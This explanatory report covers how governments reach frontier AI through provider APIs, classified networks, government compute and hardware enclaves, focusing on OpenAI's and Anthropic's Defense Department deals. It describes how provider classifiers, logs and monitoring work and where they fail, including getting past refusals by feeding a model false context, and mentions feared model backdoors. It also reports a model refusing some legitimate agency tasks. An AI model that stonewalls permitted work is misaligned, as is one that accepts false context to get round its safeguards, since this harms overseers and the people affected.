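# How governments get access to frontier AI: provider-hosted APIs, classified networks, government computers and secure enclaves

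## What has to be protected, and from whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments use such models to summarise documents, write software, look for weaknesses in computer systems and sift intelligence. An agency can send its questions over a network to the company that made the model, use a copy inside a classified cloud, run a copy on its own machines, or rely on processors that hide data from whoever operates them. The choice affects who could steal the model, who can read the questions and answers, who can change or withdraw the model, and who can check how people use it. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, so most of the terms are from American rules on classified information and cloud computing.

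### The model and the parties around it

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough computers can run the model, which is called inference. A user sends a prompt, such as a question or a stack of documents, and the computers combine it with the weights to produce an output, such as a paragraph, a piece of code or a command to another program. Inference does not change the weights, but the machine has to process both the weights and the prompt in readable form. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but on most computers it does not protect data while the processor is using it, so a person who administers the machine may be able to read both the prompt and the weights.

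The provider, the company that trained the model, adds safeguards against harmful use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives an unusually full public account of them. The order came in a lawsuit by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, against the Defense Department and other agencies. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes, and holds customers to a policy on permitted uses.

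Those layers behave differently once a model leaves the provider's servers. The training remains in the weights, although someone who holds the weights can often retrain some of it away. Monitoring works only where someone runs it, and it informs the provider only if the results are sent back. A usage policy is a contractual promise. Safeguards meant for the general public can also get in an agency's way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

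Besides the provider and the agency, a deployment usually involves a host, which runs the computers, and an integrator, which builds the software officials use to work with the model and connects the model to databases, maps or case files. Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The court found that Anthropic's role in such deployments ends when it supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor. Outside cloud companies and the department then test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

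One company can fill several of these roles. Google and Microsoft, for example, both develop models and run clouds. One service can also depend on a chain of companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the Defense Department's cloud security rules, gives the example of a firm whose software runs on a second firm's cloud in a third firm's data centre. Under its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), all three must meet the applicable requirements, and the company with the government contract is responsible for the whole chain.

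### Classified information and the networks that carry it

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) created the present American system of classification. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a 2026 post from ISOO, the government's classification oversight office, confirms that the order remains in force. An authorised official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Everything else is unclassified, but some of it, including some health records and technical data, is controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard.

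The Defense Department keeps these kinds of information on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information, and connects to the internet through guarded access points. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret material, and the department describes it as a "sensitive, compartmented information" network. Compartmented information is open only to people approved for that particular subject, so a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. Some systems are isolated further by an air gap, meaning they have no connection to less trusted networks.

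Suppose an analyst has a Secret report on shipments through a foreign port. The analyst wants a model to compare it with newspaper stories, company filings and published satellite pictures, and to list which of the report's claims outsiders could already have worked out. This ordinary task is awkward for every arrangement because the report is on SIPRNet and the public sources are on the internet. A prompt that contains the report is itself Secret, so the analyst cannot paste the report into a public chatbot.

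The output needs protection too. Under the executive order, people who extract or summarise classified information must carry its markings forward to the new document. Even an output that contains no sentences from a Secret report might need protection, because the order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the collection reveals a sensitive connection that the separate items do not. For example, a list of twelve public newspaper articles could show a reader what the report is about and which parts of it are right.

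### How a cloud service gets approval

Before an agency puts such a prompt into a cloud service, someone has to accept the risk. For unclassified work, the process starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which gives federal agencies a common method for assessing, authorising and monitoring cloud services, so that one agency can build on another's work. Accredited outside assessors check each service against a standard set of security controls, called a baseline. The baselines include Moderate and the more demanding High, and they do not address classified information.

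The Defense Department adds its own controls and grades services by Impact Level, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm losing control of it would cause. The scale has no Level 1 or 3. DISA's guide describes the four levels as follows.

| Impact Level | Information | Usual connection for Defense Department users | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some less sensitive unclassified data | Internet | Can share a cloud with the general public |
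| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet | Strong virtual separation on shared machines |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet | Dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified work |

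Approval then takes two steps. DISA grants a provisional authorization, a finding that a particular service is secure enough for data at a given level. The office that wants to use the service must then get an authorization to operate, in which its responsible official accepts the risk for the office's own system and data. A provisional authorization covers only the service named, not everything the company sells. Software that runs on an approved cloud still needs its own approval.

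These approvals are different from a security clearance. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 authorization, which covers only unclassified work. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after an 18-month vetting process, which allowed it to support classified projects. Neither the authorization nor the clearance by itself permitted an analyst to put a Secret report into a particular system.

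A cloud company cannot get a Level 6 provisional authorization until the government has cleared the facility that houses the service, and it cannot get that clearance without a contract for classified work. A company with no earlier classified contract therefore has to win one before it can finish qualifying for Level 6. DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud, on separate machines.

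DISA's guide covers classified information only up to Secret. It leaves missions above that level to other department policies and notes that the intelligence community offers approved clouds for them. Officials still use the term "Impact Level 7". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 announcement of deals with eight companies, uses it for one of the two environments in which their AI will run, but does not define it. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. It most likely means Top Secret networks, including those for compartmented information. DISA's guide lists the requirements a host must meet for Level 6 approval but has no such list for Level 7.

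### Two things called a secure enclave

The phrase "secure enclave" has two meanings, which refer to protection against different threats. DISA uses "enclave" in the network sense when it describes the infrastructure of a Level 6 cloud as "a SECRET enclave", a closed environment that contains only the service's own processing, storage and management systems. Guards, locked rooms, cleared staff and separate cables keep outsiders away, but this isolation does little to stop the enclave's own administrators from seeing what the machines are doing.

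A hardware enclave is a protected area inside a processor, designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading its contents. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, which a remote party can check. An agency can use hardware enclaves inside an isolated enclave, or use either one alone.

An isolated enclave does not have to be on government land. DISA treats equipment in a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises" if the company dedicates it to the department, manages it from separate systems, and keeps it in a locked cage, room or cabinet, among other conditions. A company can also own and operate a cloud on a military base, so a data centre's location does not reliably show who controls the model in it.

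### What each side stands to lose

Foreign intelligence services, criminals, and dishonest employees at any of the companies or in the agency threaten everyone involved. The provider and the government also have reasons to guard against each other, so stronger perimeter security at the data centre is not enough.

Theft of the model's weights would be the provider's most serious loss. A thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's monitoring or usage policy, and the provider cannot recall the copy. Each additional site that stores the weights adds people and machines that could leak them.

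An authorised customer can misuse a model without stealing it, by using it for something the provider thinks is wrong or unsafe. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* records a limit on the deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought on the open market. The court found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means and could not see the department's prompts. This lack of visibility is a separate risk, because a provider that cannot observe how its model is used may not learn of a breach of its terms, or of a dangerous fault in the model, unless the customer reports it.

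The government's most obvious risk is exposure of prompts and outputs, which show what an agency knows and what it is trying to find out. DISA warns that the department's data could be exposed through flaws in the software that separates customers on a shared machine, or through the privileged accounts of the cloud company's staff. It also warns that police who seize another customer's data could take the department's too if both are on the same storage. DISA's guide forbids cloud companies to mine the department's data or use it beyond what the contract allows. By default, though, a company owns the logs it creates about how customers use its service. Those logs may matter in the analyst's case, where the mere fact of repeated questions about one port could be informative.

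The model also has to be protected from tampering. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had a technical means of reaching a model already deployed on the department's systems. That finding concerns interference after delivery, whereas a flaw introduced during training would arrive with the weights. The main defence against such a flaw is the testing that the department and the cloud companies do beforehand. Hosts and integrators can also interfere, since they control the software around the model and could change what it receives or what the analyst gets back.

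A provider may also withdraw. It can immediately close an account on its own servers. If it has no connection to a copy of its model, it cannot switch that copy off, but it can refuse to supply the next model, and the old copy loses value as newer ones appear. The harm from withdrawal depends on how much an agency relies on one supplier. Even when the government itself chose to stop using Anthropic's products, in February 2026, President Trump's order gave the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Michael later told CNBC that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The concern is more pressing because so many people use these tools. Over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's own AI platform, within five months, according to the department.

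### The four arrangements

A provider-hosted API lets an agency send prompts to a model on servers that the provider controls, so the agency would have to send the analyst's report to the provider. In a classified network, a cleared host runs a copy of the model close to the report. With government-controlled compute, the agency keeps the copy on computers that it owns or runs. A hardware enclave limits what a machine's operator can read, and an agency can combine it with any of these three.

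The provider keeps its original weights in every case, so the table's first column refers to the copy used to answer the agency's prompts. The entries show the usual division of powers, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | Who can see the prompts | Who can update the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-hosted API | The provider | The provider, or a cloud company working for it | The agency and the provider; possibly the cloud company | The provider |
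| Classified network | The host, inside the network | A cleared cloud company or contractor | The agency; possibly the host's and integrator's cleared staff | The provider supplies a new model; the host and agency test and install it |
| Government-controlled compute | The agency | The agency or its contractor | The agency; possibly its contractor | The agency installs a new model from the provider, or modifies its own copy if the contract allows |
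| Hardware enclave | The host stores an encrypted copy, readable only inside the protected processor | The provider, a cloud company or the agency | By design, only the user and the software inside the enclave | Whoever controls the keys and the list of approved software |

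## The case for letting the provider run the model and its safeguards

The surest way for a provider to protect a model is to keep the weights on its own servers. Its security staff then have fewer machines to guard, and every request passes through software the company controls. If engineers find a fault, they can replace the model once, and all customers get the corrected version with their next request. They can retrain a filter when somebody finds a way round it. They can also look for patterns across many accounts, which may reveal misuse even when each conversation looks harmless.

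OpenAI used this reasoning to defend its February 2026 agreement with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI argued that other AI companies had weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. A company that also runs the safeguards can refuse a forbidden request, or at least might notice it.

### A request, step by step

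Suppose the analyst sets aside the Secret report on port shipments and asks the model to list every ship mentioned in the newspaper stories and company filings. On an ordinary commercial API, the analyst's software opens an encrypted connection to the provider and presents a key, a long string of characters that identifies the account. The provider's gateway checks that the key is valid and that the account may use the requested model.

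The text then usually goes to a classifier, often a smaller model, that scores it for signs of a particular harm, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A high score can block the request or just flag the account, but newspaper stories about a port will normally pass.

The next step is inference. The service adds its own standing instructions to the prompt, breaks the text into short pieces called tokens, and sends them to processors that already hold the model's weights in memory. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Training acts as a safeguard here, because the model may refuse to answer. A second classifier can read the output as it appears and cut it off partway.

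Meanwhile the service keeps a log, which typically records the account, the time, the model version and the classifier scores. It may also keep the prompt and the answer, for a period that depends on the contract. The provider's staff can search the logs for someone who keeps rewording a blocked request. The reply travels back over the encrypted connection. If the model can use tools, its reply may be a command for the analyst's software to run, and the software then sends the result back as a new request through the same checks.

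A government cloud version follows the same sequence, but the analyst logs in with an agency identity, often a smart card, and the traffic travels over NIPRNet to machines approved for the data's Impact Level. If the agency buys the model through a cloud company or a contractor, that company may run the filters and keep the logs, and the provider may see neither.

The provider also gives up some speed and say over the rules. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the department's AI platform on 9 February. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department did not approve it for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the department had wanted the right to "all lawful uses", and that OpenAI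 spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment.

The Secret report cannot enter this process, because even the government version is approved only for unclassified work. If the analyst retyped a paragraph into the unclassified tool, the filters could not prevent a breach, because the breach happens as soon as the text reaches an unclassified computer. Logging would leave more copies for security staff to find and delete. The analyst can run the public half of the task on the unclassified service and move the list of ships to SIPRNet by whatever transfer procedure the agency allows, but the comparison with the report has to happen on the classified network. A provider that wants its filters to work there has to run them inside that network.

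### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI set out to do this in an agreement it reached on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. It published parts of the agreement the next day. The models run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI keeps full discretion over what it calls its safety stack, including the right to run and update classifiers. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training.

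OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the safety stack to employees as layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its real-world use, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

"Cloud-only" doesn't specify whose cloud. According to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, although OpenAI and Amazon had just announced a partnership. Classified work needs a cleared facility, so OpenAI's software most likely runs on a cleared cloud company's machines. That would be a hybrid arrangement, in which OpenAI controls the safeguards much as it would on its own API while another company controls the computers.

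OpenAI announced three red lines. The contract language it published is narrower than the red lines themselves.

| Red line | Published contract language |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information"; from 2 March, no intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
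| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring | The system will not take over high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities |

Outside these limits, the department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", so much depends on what the law allows and who can change it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in a memo to staff that the requirement for a human in the loop when firing weapons is a department policy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth can change alone. OpenAI has answered such concerns by saying that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this, arguing that contract law does not usually work that way. The published wording only partly supports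 OpenAI, because it gives a date for the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons but not for the general reference to law, regulation and policy.

The surveillance terms drew the most criticism, and OpenAI amended them on 2 March to cover personal data that the government buys commercially. Amodei claimed that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". OpenAI therefore appeared to have won a limit on a subject where Anthropic had failed, but the amendment bars only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, explained that those words matter because officials usually describe the Americans in a bulk purchase as incidental.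 US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without, arguably, tracking any of them deliberately.

Laperruque also pointed out that the government has long maintained that "surveillance" refers to collecting data, not to searching data it already has. A language model would be most useful for searching. The contract also mentions "tracking" and "monitoring", which might cover such searches, but OpenAI has not suggested that the contract defines either word.

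The 2 March amendment also excluded the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), unless they sign a new agreement. An OpenAI researcher welcomed this in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), reasoning that these agencies do the most sensitive work and that it was "best to start in the easier cases". The analyst with the port report might therefore be able to use OpenAI's models on it if they worked on a combatant command's staff, but not if they worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Laperruque asked whether an excluded agency could get another part of the department to run the task, or use the system through a joint task force, but the published terms do not settle this.

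OpenAI did not publish the full contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that only its release could clear up the doubts. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, since that would keep the models out of urgent work such as analysis for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

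### What OpenAI could check

OpenAI wrote that its design would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". On its own API, its staff could do that by searching the logs from their offices. On a classified network, a log that contains Secret prompts is itself Secret, so it has to stay on the network, and only cleared people who need it for their work may read it. OpenAI can place a classifier beside the model to score every request, but someone with access has to look at the scores, and any report to uncleared managers has to leave out classified information. Updates to the classifiers have to be brought into the network, where the host or the agency would ordinarily test them before installation.

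In its public account, OpenAI does not say how many cleared staff there are, whether they can read prompts or only scores, or who decides when OpenAI flags a request that the department thinks is proper. The Intercept contrasted the account's brief reference to "technical experts in the loop" with the size of the department, which has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff.

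Much of the system did not yet exist when OpenAI announced it. A second report from Fortune (2026) said the red lines depended partly on technical systems that OpenAI still planned to build. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited Axios's sources as saying that nobody had formally signed the revised agreement. The next day Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the safeguard terms "are still being negotiated". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, the technical mechanisms were supposed to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

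Even so, OpenAI negotiated for more monitoring than Anthropic had. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, recorded risk scores for prompts, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not read the scores and that the software could not intervene. Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* had said that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because it is based on facts that neither side disputed. OpenAI therefore had grounds for calling its safeguards stronger on monitoring, provided that its classifiers work on the classified network as it described.

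Amodei thought such classifiers would achieve little. In the memo, which went to more than 2,000 employees and soon leaked, he called approaches of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. His main reason was that a model has only the information the user gives it, which does not show whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, or whether the records it is sorting describe Americans or foreigners. A table of names, phone numbers and purchases can look the same whether the customers consented to its use or a broker sold it. Amodei wrote that a user can often get past a refusal just by giving the model false information about the data.

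The percentages are a competitor's impression, not a measurement, and Amodei wrote the memo on a difficult day. Some of his scorn was for a classifier that Palantir had offered to both companies, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its defence contracts. Amodei later apologised for the memo (Fortune, 2026). The technical argument still holds, because better classifiers cannot supply facts that are missing from the prompt.

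OpenAI has to rely on its people as well as its classifiers. A cleared engineer who works beside the users may know where a dataset came from, and a user who lies to the model leaves a record that a cleared reviewer could later find. Both would deter some misuse. But according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, Altman told employees that operational decisions belong to the government, saying "You don't get to weigh in on that". An engineer who learned of a doubtful operation could still report it to OpenAI, which can end the contract if the department breaks it. Together, the classifiers and the staff give OpenAI a fair chance of catching careless or open breaches, but they cannot show that no breach has happened, which is what "verify" implies.

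### Weapons and the cloud

OpenAI also made an argument about weapons that does not depend on seeing the prompts. It said that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on local hardware, so a model that runs only in the cloud could not power one. This is reasonable, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link and cut it off from the data centre. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out a weapon that depends on OpenAI's model to choose a target while out of contact.

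However, designers can divide the work between the drone and the cloud. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones, like those already in use in Ukraine, in which a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer makes the split-second judgment of what is a target and everything else happens in the cloud. A large model in the cloud could plan the mission and coordinate the drones. During its own negotiations, Anthropic considered a proposal to keep its model in the cloud and out of the weapons, and rejected it for this reason. It concluded that the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to an Atlantic account relayed by Hvylya.

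The red line forbids using OpenAI's technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker thought "direct" needed clarifying, given OpenAI's part in a military trial of drone swarms. That trial involved OpenAI's open models, which anyone can download and run without the company's servers, so a cloud-only rule for its other models would not cover them.

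A model can also contribute to a strike that involves no autonomous weapon. US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran for work that included "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI's terms seem to allow the same use if a person approves each target, but that approval is less of a safeguard if people give it quickly. Laperruque pointed to Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute on each target. One operator described the human role as "a stamp of approval". Cloud-only deployment keeps the model off the weapon but has little effect on the choice of targets, where the only limits are the contract's wording and whatever the classifiers can recognise.

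### What the contract documents revealed

In September 2026, The Intercept published more evidence from over 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In March, Lawfare had complained that OpenAI would not identify the kind of contract it had signed. The papers suggest that the classified deployment was arranged through an amendment, dated 27 February, to a 2025 agreement to build prototypes. They confirm that OpenAI would place engineers inside the military and allow for sending them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

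The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which probably covers monitoring, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI got better terms, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks. An OpenAI spokesman said that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines and that the company's tools refuse uses that cross them. The public still has no figures on blocked requests and no outside audit of the safeguards.

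Under the 2025 agreements, the department could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, and the companies would advise it on AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. Provider staff who understand the missions can recognise misuse that a classifier would miss, but the arrangement also means that a company helps plan the work it is supposed to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products and wanted independent assessment instead.

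The department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The phrase appears in version P00003 of the contract, and a separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with that number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the text was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation while the department looked into it. Biddle noted that the lawsuit had sought only final contracts and that none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

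Whichever account is right, the department wanted fewer refusals, but Altman told employees that the government would respect refusals as a safeguard. OpenAI can keep that safeguard as long as the department wants its models badly enough. Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Altman hoped to have the best models, so that the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". At the same meeting, he warned that Elon Musk's xAI might offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. By then xAI already had an agreement to put its models on classified systems.

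## The case for running models inside classified networks

An analyst cannot send a Secret report to the provider's servers, but a copy of the model can run on the classified network that holds the report. Supporters want the model to be on the same network as the secret data, controlled by people with clearances, and out of reach of the company that trained it. Classification rules already require an approved network and cleared staff. The further demand to keep the provider out comes mainly from defence officials who do not want a company to be able to interrupt a military operation.

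Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled worrying, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in a future fight, and took the question to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Thayer (2026), a lawyer who supported the department in the Anthropic litigation, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

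Isolation deals with only part of this. A copy inside the network keeps working if the provider's own servers fail or the provider closes the agency's account. But it can still refuse a task, because refusals are trained into its weights. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld one of the department's actions against Anthropic, found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. In the parallel California case, the government repeatedly cited the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. So officials who want the model inside the network usually want it trained differently too.

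### How a model gets there

Most classified deployments use a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company builds to resemble its commercial ones but connects only to classified networks. Amazon opened one for Top Secret work in 2014 and another for Secret work in 2017, and Microsoft runs similar regions. Agencies kept data and software in these clouds before large language models became useful, but the clouds did not have the models or enough of the specialised processors that run them.

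The provider first gives the weights, often hundreds of gigabytes or more, to the cloud company or contractor. Companies have said little in public about how particular models cross the air gap, but the usual method for moving large software also works for weights. The sender encrypts the files and computes a hash, a short string that changes if the files change. Staff then carry the files across on approved drives or send them through a link whose hardware lets data travel only to the classified side. Other staff there scan the files for malicious code, recompute the hash and check that it matches.

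A matching hash proves that nobody changed the model on the way, but not that the model was sound when it left. Some older file formats for storing weights can run a hidden program when opened, so a cautious host will accept only formats that hold plain numbers. The host also has to bring over any monitoring tools and the software that loads the weights onto the processors, and check those separately.

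Next, the cloud company and the department test the model for security weaknesses and evaluate how well it does the work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude's testers write prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare the model's behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the testing, but it answers the department's questions and responds to feedback. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, called the process "rigorous and multilayered". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, because good government testing undercuts the charge that Anthropic could slip something harmful into the model. The government did not rebut the description of the testing in the California case. The test results and pass marks are not public.

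Once an official has accepted the risk and signed the authorization to operate, an integrator connects the model to mission software, which largely determines what the model can do. Without any connections, it can only answer questions about text that a user pastes in. If it is linked to a database of ship movements and allowed to run searches, it can do hours of an analyst's work, but its mistakes can also do more damage.

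Replacing a model repeats most of this process. The court found that Claude cannot receive a small patch like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The host transfers the new weights into the network, the testers examine them, and the integrator checks that software built around the old model still works. A new model may be better on average but worse at handling one agency's forms.

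Supporters see an advantage in the department's control over when the model's weights change. A provider can change a model on its own servers between one request and the next. Inside the classified network, users get the weights that testers approved until the department agrees to a new set. However, the integrator can still change the standing instructions, documents and tools, any of which can alter the answers.

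### The port report on SIPRNet

The analyst can do the whole comparison in one place, but someone first has to copy the public material to SIPRNet. Moving newspaper stories and company filings onto a classified network is easier than moving anything off it, because no secrets leave. Staff still have to scan the files, and the model can't use an article that nobody has transferred.

The next steps usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how contractors build such systems for defence and intelligence agencies. The software splits the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a searchable vector database. When the analyst asks which of the report's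 claims outsiders could have worked out, the software turns the question into numbers too and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.

At this point, the software should apply access rules and search only the libraries that the analyst has permission to read. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company, Unstructured, prepares documents for these systems, told German that an Iraq analyst should not be reading reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If an agency trained one model on all its secrets, he said, any user might be able to extract them, and "compartmentalization goes out the window". With retrieval, the secrets stay in separate libraries and the model receives only what the software gives it for that question.

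The software then sends the question, the relevant parts of the Secret report and the matching news passages to the model, which runs on the host's machines inside the same network. The answer might be that two newspapers had already reported the ship's name and arrival date, but that nothing in the public material identified its cargo. The answer appears on the analyst's screen with its classification markings and stays on SIPRNet.

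A lookup error could make this result wrong without anyone noticing. If a newspaper used an older name for the port, the software might miss the story, and the model would wrongly report that a claim was still secret. The analyst can reduce this risk by searching for alternative names and opening the sources behind each line. Nobody at the provider would see the mistake, because nothing about the exchange leaves the network.

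### From GPT-4 to Claude Gov

Microsoft made an early attempt at this arrangement. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into a cloud cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. The model could read files that users gave it but did not learn from them. The service was running, although the agencies still had to test and accredit it. OpenAI had trained the model and Microsoft hosted it, and later deployments divided the work in the same way.

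Anthropic reached classified users through two other companies. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir supplied the software platform and Amazon Web Services the cloud, German reports. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir that November, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Palantir's platform was approved for information up to Secret. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said the company was the first frontier developer to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. This claim is compatible with Microsoft's earlier service if it covers only developers that arranged the deployment themselves, or excludes services still awaiting accreditation.

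In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. It again got access through partners' platforms. Amodei said national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The two California orders and Anthropic's brief show how Claude Gov's safeguards differed from those on the commercial version.

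| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | May refuse to work with classified material | Handles classified material, including documents marked Top Secret |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Anthropic's view of the monitoring | Can see what its safeguards detect | Cannot see the scores |
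| Usage policy | Anthropic's general restrictions | Fewer restrictions; permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

The department's version of the policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court called it "a purely contractual limit". The contract was also indirect, because it was the companies running the platforms that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from somebody else and then raise it with a partner whose main customer was the department.

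If an official had loaded a bulk file of Americans' location records and asked Claude Gov to pick out everyone who had visited a certain mosque, the model might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, the monitor might have given the prompt a high score, but the work would have continued. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence its models only before deployment. The department could admit Anthropic's cleared engineers, but they would work under the department's supervision and for its purposes.

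Anthropic therefore gave up nearly all the control that OpenAI later sought in its own classified agreement. A supporter of classified deployment would consider Claude Gov close to ideal, because the department had a capable model, trained for secret documents, that the provider could not monitor or switch off. The department did not object to the usage policy at first, and according to Anthropic's evidence it was pleased with the models and expanded their use. In the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

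### The agreements of May 2026

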